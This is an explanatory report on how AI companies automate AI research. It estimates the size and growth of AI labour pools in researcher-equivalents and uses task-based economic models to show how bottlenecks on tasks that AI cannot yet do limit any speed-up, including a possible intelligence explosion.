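# Automation of AI research and the growth of AI labour

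## What is AI research automation, and what is a pool of AI labour?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better: thinking up ideas, writing code, assembling data, running experiments, training models and testing them. AI R&D automation is the transfer of these tasks from people to AI systems. As of late 2026, the leading AI companies give a large part of this work to their own models, mostly as agents. An agent is a model that receives a goal, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and keeps going until it finishes or gets stuck.

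Much of the interest in automating AI research comes from a possible feedback loop. If better AI systems do more research, and that research yields better AI systems, progress might speed up without anyone hiring more staff or buying more chips. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes some observers who see the start of such a loop and others who see one more software tool, whose adoption is comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The expert workshop behind the report reached no consensus, partly because the two camps hold different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

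### One cycle of development

Standard job descriptions are little help in identifying the tasks that make up AI research. In O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, the entry for computer and information research scientists lists tasks so broad that they could describe almost any technical job. The research group Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list in June 2026, which divides AI R&D into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

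Suppose a team starts an ordinary project to reduce the mistakes its next model makes on long programming jobs. A human still has to decide first that the problem deserves people and chips. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the same account of research at the company, and adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

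Next the team needs code. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The engineer describes the aim and checks the result. The project also needs data, such as practice problems that a computer can score automatically, and models produce these too. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such training environments, far more than one person could build by hand.

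The team tests the idea in small experiments before committing months of computing to it. Agents launch these experiments, watch for crashes and look for bugs. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments were broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. People still often step in to correct the agents, especially on longer tasks.

If the trials look good, the idea goes into a main training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers on a very large number of chips and can take three months or more. Agents help to monitor the run and repair the software around it, while people decide whether to enlarge or stop it. In the evaluation that follows, another model now does much of the grading that once needed a human reader (researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"), and people decide which results to believe and whether to release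 the model. The company's own researchers often get the new model before the public does, so they start the next cycle with a better assistant.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a split in which people supply the goal and the model can often find the method without help. Companies have an interest in how capable their products look, so it's useful that an outside test points to a similar gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training technique on their own, and the agents fell far short of the improvement human researchers had achieved.

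The human-only share is the share of AI R&D work, weighted by working time, that AI systems cannot yet do. Its importance is disputed. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's leading language models) arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents already do the kind of work that advances the field. The objection is that work on the wrong problem is worthless, and Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may not give AI systems the judgement to choose the right one. Working time is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a decision that takes a person ten minutes can hold up a thousand agents.

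### Four inputs to research

Human researchers are the most familiar input. The other three are uses of computing power, which the field calls compute:

- Inference compute runs trained models, including the ones that do research.
- Experimental compute pays for trial runs and tests that do not produce a released model.
- Training compute trains a model.

These uses compete, since a chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time. Companies can reassign chips fairly quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model in August 2026, its other models took up most of the freed capacity.

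*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) arranges the inputs in two stages. Researchers, inference compute and experimental compute together produce better methods. Training compute and data then turn those methods into more capable models. Algorithmic efficiency links the two stages. It measures how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, in training or in running a model. If a new method matches last year's model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

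### A workforce made of copies

The AI labour pool is all the research work that copies of a trained AI model can supply at a given time. Its unit is the researcher-equivalent, the work that one human researcher would do in the same period. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate and can't be duplicated, but a trained model is a file, so a company that has paid for the training once can run as many copies as its chips will hold, day and night.

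Some made-up numbers show what sets its size. Suppose a company has enough inference compute for 10,000 copies, and each copy does as much in a day as one researcher on the tasks it can handle. The pool is then 10,000 researcher-equivalents. Doubling the chips raises it to 20,000. So does rewriting the software so that each copy needs half the computing power, with no new chips at all. And so does training an abler model that gets through the same tasks in half the time. (The real figures could be much larger: Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if models reached expert level at today's running costs.)

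Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

where $K$ is inference compute, $C$ is the capability of the model and $\gamma$ says how much capability counts relative to sheer numbers. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a fourfold rise in $C$ is worth as much as a doubling of $K$.

A single number can't fully describe a pool of AI labour. Chan and colleagues point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may never replace one brilliant one. Researchers working on the same problem may also duplicate each other's efforts, and adding more copies of an AI doesn't directly help with the share of the work that only humans can do.

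A better method lets the company run more copies, or train a more capable model, on the chips it already has. Either way the pool grows, and a larger pool can find the next improvement sooner, which creates a feedback loop. Earlier technologies had such loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it replaces people in a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the process. The software loop is also fast, because a company can use a new model for research almost immediately, whereas it has to wait for factories and construction to get new chips. In a slower loop, better models earn revenue that the company spends on more chips.

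### Elasticity and substitution

Whether the loop amounts to much depends on how strongly each link passes its gains on to the next. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a car uses petrol at a steady rate, 10% more petrol takes it 10% further, an elasticity of one. A restaurant that hires 10% more cooks but buys no new ovens might serve only about 5% more meals, an elasticity of about 0.5. In symbols, the elasticity of an output $Y$ with respect to an input $X$ is

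$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

and when $Y = X^a$ it is simply the exponent $a$. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of cooks multiplies the meals by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41.

Elasticities multiply along a chain. If improving algorithms by 1% makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% increase in capability lets models find improvements 0.8% faster, then improving algorithms by 1% speeds up discovery by 0.4%.

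The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. It is high for butter and margarine, because a baker switches when either gets expensive, and zero for left and right shoes. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits total output, however plentiful the other becomes. For example, if a journey takes one hour by car and one hour by ferry, a car ten times as fast cuts the trip from 120 minutes to 66, and an infinitely fast car still leaves the 60 minutes on the ferry.

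In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as human review became a bottleneck once agents wrote more of the code. How much the limit constrains AI R&D as a whole depends largely on whether AI labour can replace human judgement and whether extra labour of any kind can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, and there is little evidence on either question.

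### Helping, replacing and accelerating

People often confuse the claims that AI helps with research, that AI could do all of it, and that progress will keep accelerating as a result. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because writers use it for any of the three. AISI applies it to full automation with no human intervention. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Wen (2026) instead asks whether a system turns its gains into a greater ability to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet this criterion.

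AI clearly helps with research in late 2026. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D as automation, and by that definition automation has been under way for years.

AI could do all of the research once it reached what Cunningham and colleagues call automatability, the point where AI can, without help, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. AI has not reached this point. Even if it did, automation would not be guaranteed, because companies might keep employing researchers for some time due to regulation or because organisations are slow to change.

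Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this. Suppose AI does all the research and each new generation of models enlarges the labour pool by half. If the next generation takes twice as much work as the last, it will take a third longer to arrive, and progress will slow even though no humans are involved. If it takes only 20% more work, it will arrive in a fifth less time. Whether the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model of full automation, acceleration requires an $r$ above one.

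Acceleration also doesn't strictly require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for it that depends on the strength of the feedback. The feedback could pass the threshold for a while with people still doing part of the work, then fall back below it when a step that hasn't been automated limits progress. Their rough calculation puts the feedback below the threshold for now. Wen likewise finds that systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce their next updates, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

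A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by software advances alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Writers differ on how extreme an acceleration must be to count as an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

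Uplift, the factor by which AI use raises the output of people doing a task or job, is evidence about how much AI helps them. The time horizon is evidence about whether AI can replace them. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Automation levels grade how much of a kind of work AI does, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). AI could score high on any of these measures without AI progress ever becoming self-sustaining.

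### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, stated the idea in its classic form in an essay he wrote in 1964 and published in 1965. He reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Good inferred acceleration from full automation without accounting for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in works from 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it. The economist Charles Jones had already allowed for increasing difficulty in a growth model published in 1995. In his model, new ideas depend on research labour and on the existing stock of ideas, and a larger stock can make the next idea either easier or harder to find. In 2017,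 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early formal account of how a rapid AI takeoff might unfold. Cunningham and colleagues treat Davidson's model and the 2017 paper as the foundation of the economic literature on recursive self-improvement.

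## How large is the pool of AI labour, and how fast does it grow?

AI companies don't publish the size of their AI labour pools in researcher-equivalents, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips running research agents. They multiply that number by the work each chip does in a day, then divide by the work a human researcher does in a day. Work is hard to measure directly, so most estimates count tokens, the pieces of text (about three-quarters of a word each) that a language model reads and writes.

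### From chips to researchers

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues go through the calculation for OpenAI:

- OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about $10^{13}$ (ten trillion) tokens a day.
- On RE-Bench, a test that compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks, models wrote $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day.
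- Dividing daily tokens by tokens per researcher-day gives the workforce:

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

This pool of AI labour is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes expert-level AI that needs no more computing power to run than today's models. No such AI exists yet, and the first model to match a top researcher could easily need more, because it might be much larger or have to run for much longer on each task. If it needed a hundred times as much computing power per researcher-day, the pool would shrink from 20 million to 200,000. To reach even that number, OpenAI would have to use all its inference compute for research and leave none for customers. If it set aside 5%, the pool would be 10,000, which is much closer to the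 thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, which estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first was based on the chips OpenAI then had for running models, which were equal to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for outside developers' use gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

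Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work was harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But on software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Epoch also tried an older approach that doesn't use tokens and instead compares the chips' computing power with a rough estimate of the brain's.

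| Basis of the estimate | Daily capacity | Needed for one worker-day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Arithmetic of the brain (Epoch AI) | $10^{25}$ operations | about $10^{20}$ operations | 100,000 |

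Epoch combined the two token methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the third column. The token counts don't resolve it, partly because they vary with the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts. The same pool might be worth 20 million people at one job and 2 million at another. *Counting AGIs*, an earlier attempt to estimate the number of human-level AI systems from available compute, shows how much depends on running costs. If such systems are expensive to run, the world just after their arrival looks virtually unchanged, but if they are cheap, there could be hundreds of millions of them.

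In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate the whole industry's supply of AI labour from projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production. They calculate how many chips the shipments for 2025 to 2027 could equip, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, those agents could supply the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion. The numbers are so high partly because an agent running day and night works as many hours as about four employees. The estimates cover all kinds of work, at whatever quality the model can manage, and only a small part of the hours would go to AI research.

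### How the pool grows

A company's pool can grow because the company gets more chips, gives a larger share of them to research agents, or gets more research out of each chip. If $H$ is the company's total computing capacity, $s$ the share that runs research agents and $w$ the research work per unit of computing, the pool is

$$P = H \times s \times w$$

and the growth factors multiply. A company that quadruples its chips, doubles the agents' share and triples the work per chip has a pool 24 times as large.

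The best-known calculation of this growth, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), multiplies two factors and leaves out the share. The computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the price of running a model of a given capability was falling about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Together, the two factors give an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year.

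The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. An annual increase of 2,400% in AI research effort is 600 times as large, which is the basis for the paper's claim that AI research effort grows more than 500 times faster than human effort. This comparison of growth rates does not measure how much research AI does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the trends last until AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, total research effort would then grow at roughly the AI rate.

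They don't expect the trends to continue unchanged. In their moderate scenario for the coming decade, which assumes no software feedback loop, AI research effort grows at least 12-fold a year on average. A conservative scenario covers the decade after AI matches human effort and assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger. In that scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million in ten years. The case for a very large AI workforce therefore doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate, but it does depend on AI being able to do essentially all the thinking that research requires.

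### Updating the figures

More than a year later, chip supply is growing at about the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026).

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip serves models, and finds that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that a chip's inference performance can improve much more than its arithmetic speed suggests. An agent well into a long task has to fetch a lot of stored text for every token it writes,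 so a chip with faster memory can serve more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster.

Prices have also fallen a little faster than in the 2025 calculation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost a hundred times too much to employ as a researcher would become affordable in under two years.

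Multiplying the 13-fold yearly fall in prices by the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing suggests that the pool grows about 34-fold a year. Using the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity instead would give 60, but that counts newer chips twice, since they both raise inference capacity and lower the price of running a model. Using raw computing avoids most of this overlap. The estimate of 34 is probably still somewhat high, because prices also fall when raw computing gets cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25 has the same flaw. The newer data therefore give no sign that growth has slowed since 2025, but they are too rough to show that it has sped up.

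A larger problem is that the price figures are for a fixed level of performance. Companies want their newest models for research, and a new model may cost as much to run as the previous one did at launch. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that developers would choose fewer, smarter AI researchers over more copies of the old ones only when the smarter ones were worth more, so 25-fold should if anything be an underestimate. This seems right, but it means that much of the growth would be in the quality of the researchers, which a headcount measures poorly.

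The leading developers' stocks of chips have been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These companies can outgrow the industry only while other firms hold a large share of the world's chips. After that, their growth would have to slow towards that of total supply.

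### Large increases from a small base

The fastest recent growth has come from the share of chips that companies give to research agents. In its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which is a doubling about every four weeks. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling roughly every month.

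A share can't exceed 100%, so one that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. Growth from 0.5% to 50% and growth from 0.01% to 1% are both 100-fold. OpenAI started from light use of agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that through August 2025, the company's average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, its coding agent, and most of the rest on ChatGPT.

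A small base can be misleading. Suppose a company has 10,000 human researchers, a number that grows 4% a year, and an AI pool equivalent to 10 researchers that grows 25-fold a year. Assume also, unrealistically, that the AI researchers can do everything the humans can.

| Year | Human researchers | AI pool | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | |
| 1 | 10,400 | 250 | 1.06 times |
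| 2 | 10,816 | 6,250 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 11,249 | 156,250 | 9.8 times |

In the first year the pool of AI labour grows 25-fold but still adds little to the company's total. Two years later, at the same growth rate, AI supplies over 90% of the labour. It is therefore hard to infer from a huge percentage rise that AI already does much of the research, or from a small current contribution that it will stay small.

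Agents' share of research compute has to stop growing much sooner than chips or efficiency do. If agents now use 10% of OpenAI's research compute, their share can grow at most tenfold, and well before then they would be taking chips away from the experiments they are meant to run. Outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI is to this limit. Epoch AI's data explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). But Cunningham and colleagues still list how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns, and ask companies to publish it.

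Anthropic has given an absolute figure of about 30,000 internal agents. If they all ran continuously, they would work as many hours as roughly 126,000 full-time employees. The true pool could be far smaller because agents sit idle while experiments run, and people discard some of their work. But a few agents may also do a person's weekly work in an afternoon, so the number of agents doesn't set a firm upper limit on the pool.

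### What a researcher-equivalent leaves out

It is easy to picture one researcher-equivalent as an extra person on the team, but a million are much harder to interpret, because no research field has ever gained a million people at once.

Some copies of an AI model would duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and it may be worse for AI than for people. Human researchers differ in training and taste, whereas copies of one model are likely to try similar ideas first when given the same problem. A company can assign them different approaches, but a person or an AI then has to divide up the work and combine the results.

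Many problems also have steps that must happen in order. If fixing one bug in a training run reveals the next, a thousand agents can't start on the tenth bug until the ninth is fixed. Companies can get around some of this by running fewer agents at higher speed. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, extra inference compute can give each AI researcher more sequential thinking time instead of adding more researchers. A pool of 20 million working at human speed might be more useful as 1 million working 20 times as fast, if the hardware allows it.

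Growth models often represent these losses with $\lambda$, the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research labour. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. Chan and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 1.4, an average over three subfields of AI research, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Applying this number to an AI workforce of millions would be rash, because the underlying study measured labour by counting people who had published papers, and economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. In a more cautious estimate that allows for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into that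 decade.

The most serious doubt about headcounts is whether running more copies can make up for a weaker model at all. Under the formula $N = K C^{\gamma}$ from the previous section, it always can. In practice, it works for some problems. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of solving it at least once. But the company also has to pick out a right answer from the 3,000 attempts. This is easy when a computer can score the result, such as a faster piece of code, and hard when the result is a research direction that takes months to test. Copies that share a blind spot also don't make independent attempts, and if the chance of success is zero, more attempts won't help.

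MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human brains and years of education vary only modestly. If AI researchers differ in the same way, counting them overstates what today's models could contribute and understates the effect of a better model. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the effect of a better model could be understated. Their simplest calculation assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If extra copies can't make up for quality, a more capable model would enlarge the effective workforce by more than this calculation implies.

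## How does automating more tasks change what a larger AI workforce is worth?

In standard growth models, enough weak researchers can make up for a strong one, so enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and instead splits research into tasks, so that extra copies of an AI model help only with the tasks it can do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had built this kind of task-based model to study automation in the wider economy and also applied it to the production of new ideas.

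### Research as a set of tasks

The model assumes that research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Four quantities describe a company's research at a given moment:

- $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, so the human-only share is $1-\alpha$.
- $L$ is human labour, the company's stock of researchers.
- $X$ is AI labour, the size of the AI labour pool in researcher-equivalents.
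- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which lies between zero and one.

On a task that AI can do, people and AI are interchangeable, and better work counts as more work. If a new model writes better code for the same computing power, $X$ goes up, but $\alpha$ goes up only when AI becomes able to do a new task.

When AI labour is plentiful, researchers leave AI's tasks alone and concentrate on the rest. The pool spreads evenly over its share of the tasks, so each gets $X/\alpha$ of labour, and each human-only task gets $L/(1-\alpha)$. Combining all the tasks gives total research output:

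$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-p} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-p}\right]^{-1/p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{\sigma} - 1$$

Without AI, $R$ equals $L$, so an $R$ of 5 with an $L$ of 1 means the company gets five times as much research as its staff could do alone. This doesn't mean AI progresses five times as fast, because some of the research may duplicate other work and because ideas get harder to find.

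### What a tenfold larger pool adds

The formula is much simpler when $\sigma$ is 0.5:

$$R = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\alpha^2}{X} + \dfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{L}}$$

Let $L = 1$ stand for the company's whole research staff, so that $X = 10$ is an AI pool worth ten times the staff. If AI can do half the tasks, each of those gets 20 units of labour and each human-only task gets 2. The formula combines these figures like speeds over the two halves of a journey, so the slower half limits the average. Someone who covers half the distance at 20 km/h and the other half at 2 km/h averages 3.64 km/h, and $R$ is likewise 3.64. With a pool ten times as large, the speed over the fast half rises to 200 km/h, but the average rises only to 3.96 km/h.

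| Share of tasks AI can do ($\alpha$) | AI labour ($X$) | Research output ($R$) | AI labour's share of the marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.64 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.96 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.0 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 55.2 | 45% |

The same tenfold increase in the pool increases research by 9% when AI can do half the tasks, and multiplies it by five when AI can do 90% of them. Automating more tasks also has a larger effect when the pool is larger. Going from 50% to 90% automation triples research with the small pool and multiplies it by 14 with the large one.

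The last column shows how much an additional bit of AI labour matters. If a company had 1% more of both human and AI labour, it would get 1% more research, and the column gives the part of that gain that comes from AI. (This is the elasticity of $R$ with respect to $X$.) In the first row, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.09% to research and 1% more researchers add 0.91%. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the ratio of AI's contribution to the human contribution is

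$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{2} \Big/ \; \frac{X}{L}$$

Automating more tasks raises this ratio, while enlarging the pool of AI labour without automating more tasks lowers it. If AI could do half the tasks at the start of a year and the pool grew 25-fold during that year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated, AI would have to do 83% of the tasks by the end to keep the ratio the same. If a company's pool grows quickly but the list of tasks AI can do grows slowly, each addition to the pool will matter less, even as AI labour makes up nearly all of the company's total labour.

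Aghion and colleagues describe these opposing forces as a race, and link it to an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries that quickly become more productive, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while spending shifts to services that are hard to improve. Similarly, the more AI labour a company has, the more its progress depends on the tasks AI still can't do.

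In this model, automating more tasks mainly makes human labour more powerful, rather than AI labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that each time the share of human-only tasks halves, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, while AI labour has to spread over more tasks. In the formula for $\sigma = 0.5$, a unit of either kind of labour counts as 4 units at 50% automation. At 90% automation, a unit of human labour counts as 100 and a unit of AI labour as only 1.2. The company still gains from automation because it has much more AI labour than human labour. In the last row of the table, a 1% increase in the human staff is worth more than a 1% increase in an AI workforce a hundred times its size.

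### The ceiling

With unlimited AI labour, the AI term in the formula disappears, because $X$ has a negative exponent when $\sigma$ is below one. What remains is the most research the company can do until AI learns new tasks:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ the ceiling is $L/(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 4 at 50% automation and 100 at 90%. The company in the second row of the table, at 3.96, already has 99% of the research it could get from an infinite pool.

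The ceiling has two sources. People can concentrate on fewer tasks, which multiplies research by $1/(1-\alpha)$. Very thorough work on the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage elsewhere, and this part depends heavily on $\sigma$:

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Ceiling at 50% automation | Ceiling at 90% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
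| 0.61 (Tadepalli's main case) | 5.9 | 366 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 100,000 |

In the worked example with half the tasks automated, raising the pool from 10 to 100 nearly doubles research when $\sigma$ is 0.8, from 5.4 to 10.7. The same increase raised research by 9% when $\sigma$ was 0.5. AI's share of the marginal contribution still falls as the pool grows, but only from 36% to 24%. When $\sigma$ is one, there is no ceiling, and a tenfold larger pool always multiplies research by about 3.2 if half the tasks are automated.

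Two people who put $\sigma$ at 0.5 and 0.8 could agree on how many tasks AI can do and how many copies a company can run, and still disagree sharply about what the copies are worth. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83, a range wide enough that a company could gain almost nothing from a larger pool of copies or a great deal.

At a given $\sigma$, the ceiling is probably too high for real companies, because the model assumes that every researcher is equally good at every task. It assumes, for example, that an engineer who no longer has to write code would be just as useful at choosing research directions. If nobody could switch tasks, and people whose tasks were automated had nothing to do, the ceiling with $\sigma$ at 0.5 would be 2 instead of 4 at 50% automation, and 10 instead of 100 at 90%. The real ceiling is presumably somewhere in between, since many engineers have some research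 judgement and companies can hire for the skills they lack.

New tasks could also lower the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek warn that projections from a fixed list of occupational tasks may understate how far away full automation is, because automation has historically come with new kinds of work. In AI research, one example is checking what agents have done. If AI does 100 hours of coding that people used to do, and people then spend 30 hours reviewing the code, the human-only share falls by much less than one would estimate from the list of automated tasks. But Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched every human ability could do the new tasks too.

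*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys later economic models that reach similar conclusions about bottlenecks. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, for example, AI can automate tasks in producing both goods and ideas, but the tasks that improve slowly still hold back growth when $\sigma$ is below one.

### When AI labour is spread too thin

A small pool imposes a different limit. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, each one gets less AI labour, until an automated task gets no more than a human-only task does. This happens when $X/\alpha = L/(1-\alpha)$, which gives

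$$\alpha = \frac{X}{L+X}$$

Past this point, automating more tasks does not increase total research. The AI workforce is too small to cover all the tasks AI could do, so people go back to working on some of them, and total research is $L + X$.

With a pool ten times the size of the staff, more automation raises $R$ only until 91% of tasks are automated. The third row of the table is close to that limit, with an $R$ of 10.99 out of a maximum of 11. With a pool a hundred times the size of the staff, $R$ keeps rising until 99% of tasks are automated.

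This could matter if the first AI system able to do most research tasks is very expensive to run. Suppose a company can afford an AI pool only half the size of its human staff. Research output can then be at most 1.5 times what the staff would produce alone, and it reaches that level once AI can do a third of the tasks. Teaching the system the other two-thirds would add nothing until the system became cheaper to run or the company got more chips. Each researcher-equivalent gained in those ways would add one full unit of research.

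Research can never exceed the smaller of $L + X$ and the ceiling. A company with a vast pool of labour and limited automation is close to the ceiling, so it gains most from new abilities. A company whose AI can do nearly every task, but at great cost, gains most from lowering that cost. So it is hard to say in general whether a more capable model or a cheaper one would speed up research more.

### Three meanings of "AI's share"

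The claim that AI accounts for half of a company's research could mean half the tasks, half the spending or half the marginal contribution, which can differ widely. In the second row of the worked example, AI does 50% of the tasks and supplies 99% of the labour, measured in researcher-equivalents, but makes 1% of the marginal contribution.

AI's share of spending depends on what AI labour costs. Suppose a researcher-equivalent of AI labour costs a hundredth as much as a human researcher. In the second row, the company has 100 researcher-equivalents per human, so it spends half its budget on AI labour for 1% of the marginal contribution. It would get more research for the same budget by using less AI labour and hiring more people. At these prices, with half the tasks automated, the best mix is 10 researcher-equivalents per human. AI then accounts for 9% of both spending and the marginal contribution,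 as in the first row.

These two percentages match for a general reason. A company that gets its research as cheaply as possible moves money between inputs until the last dollar buys the same amount of research everywhere. If doubling all inputs doubles research, each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use this argument because elasticities are very hard to measure directly, whereas a company can look up its spending. They get from it a simple expression for how much a more capable model adds to research effort:

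$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma S_K$$

Here $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes to inference compute, and $\gamma$ is the exponent on capability in $N = K C^{\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 and inference took 10% of spending, a 1% increase in model capability would raise research effort by 0.05%.

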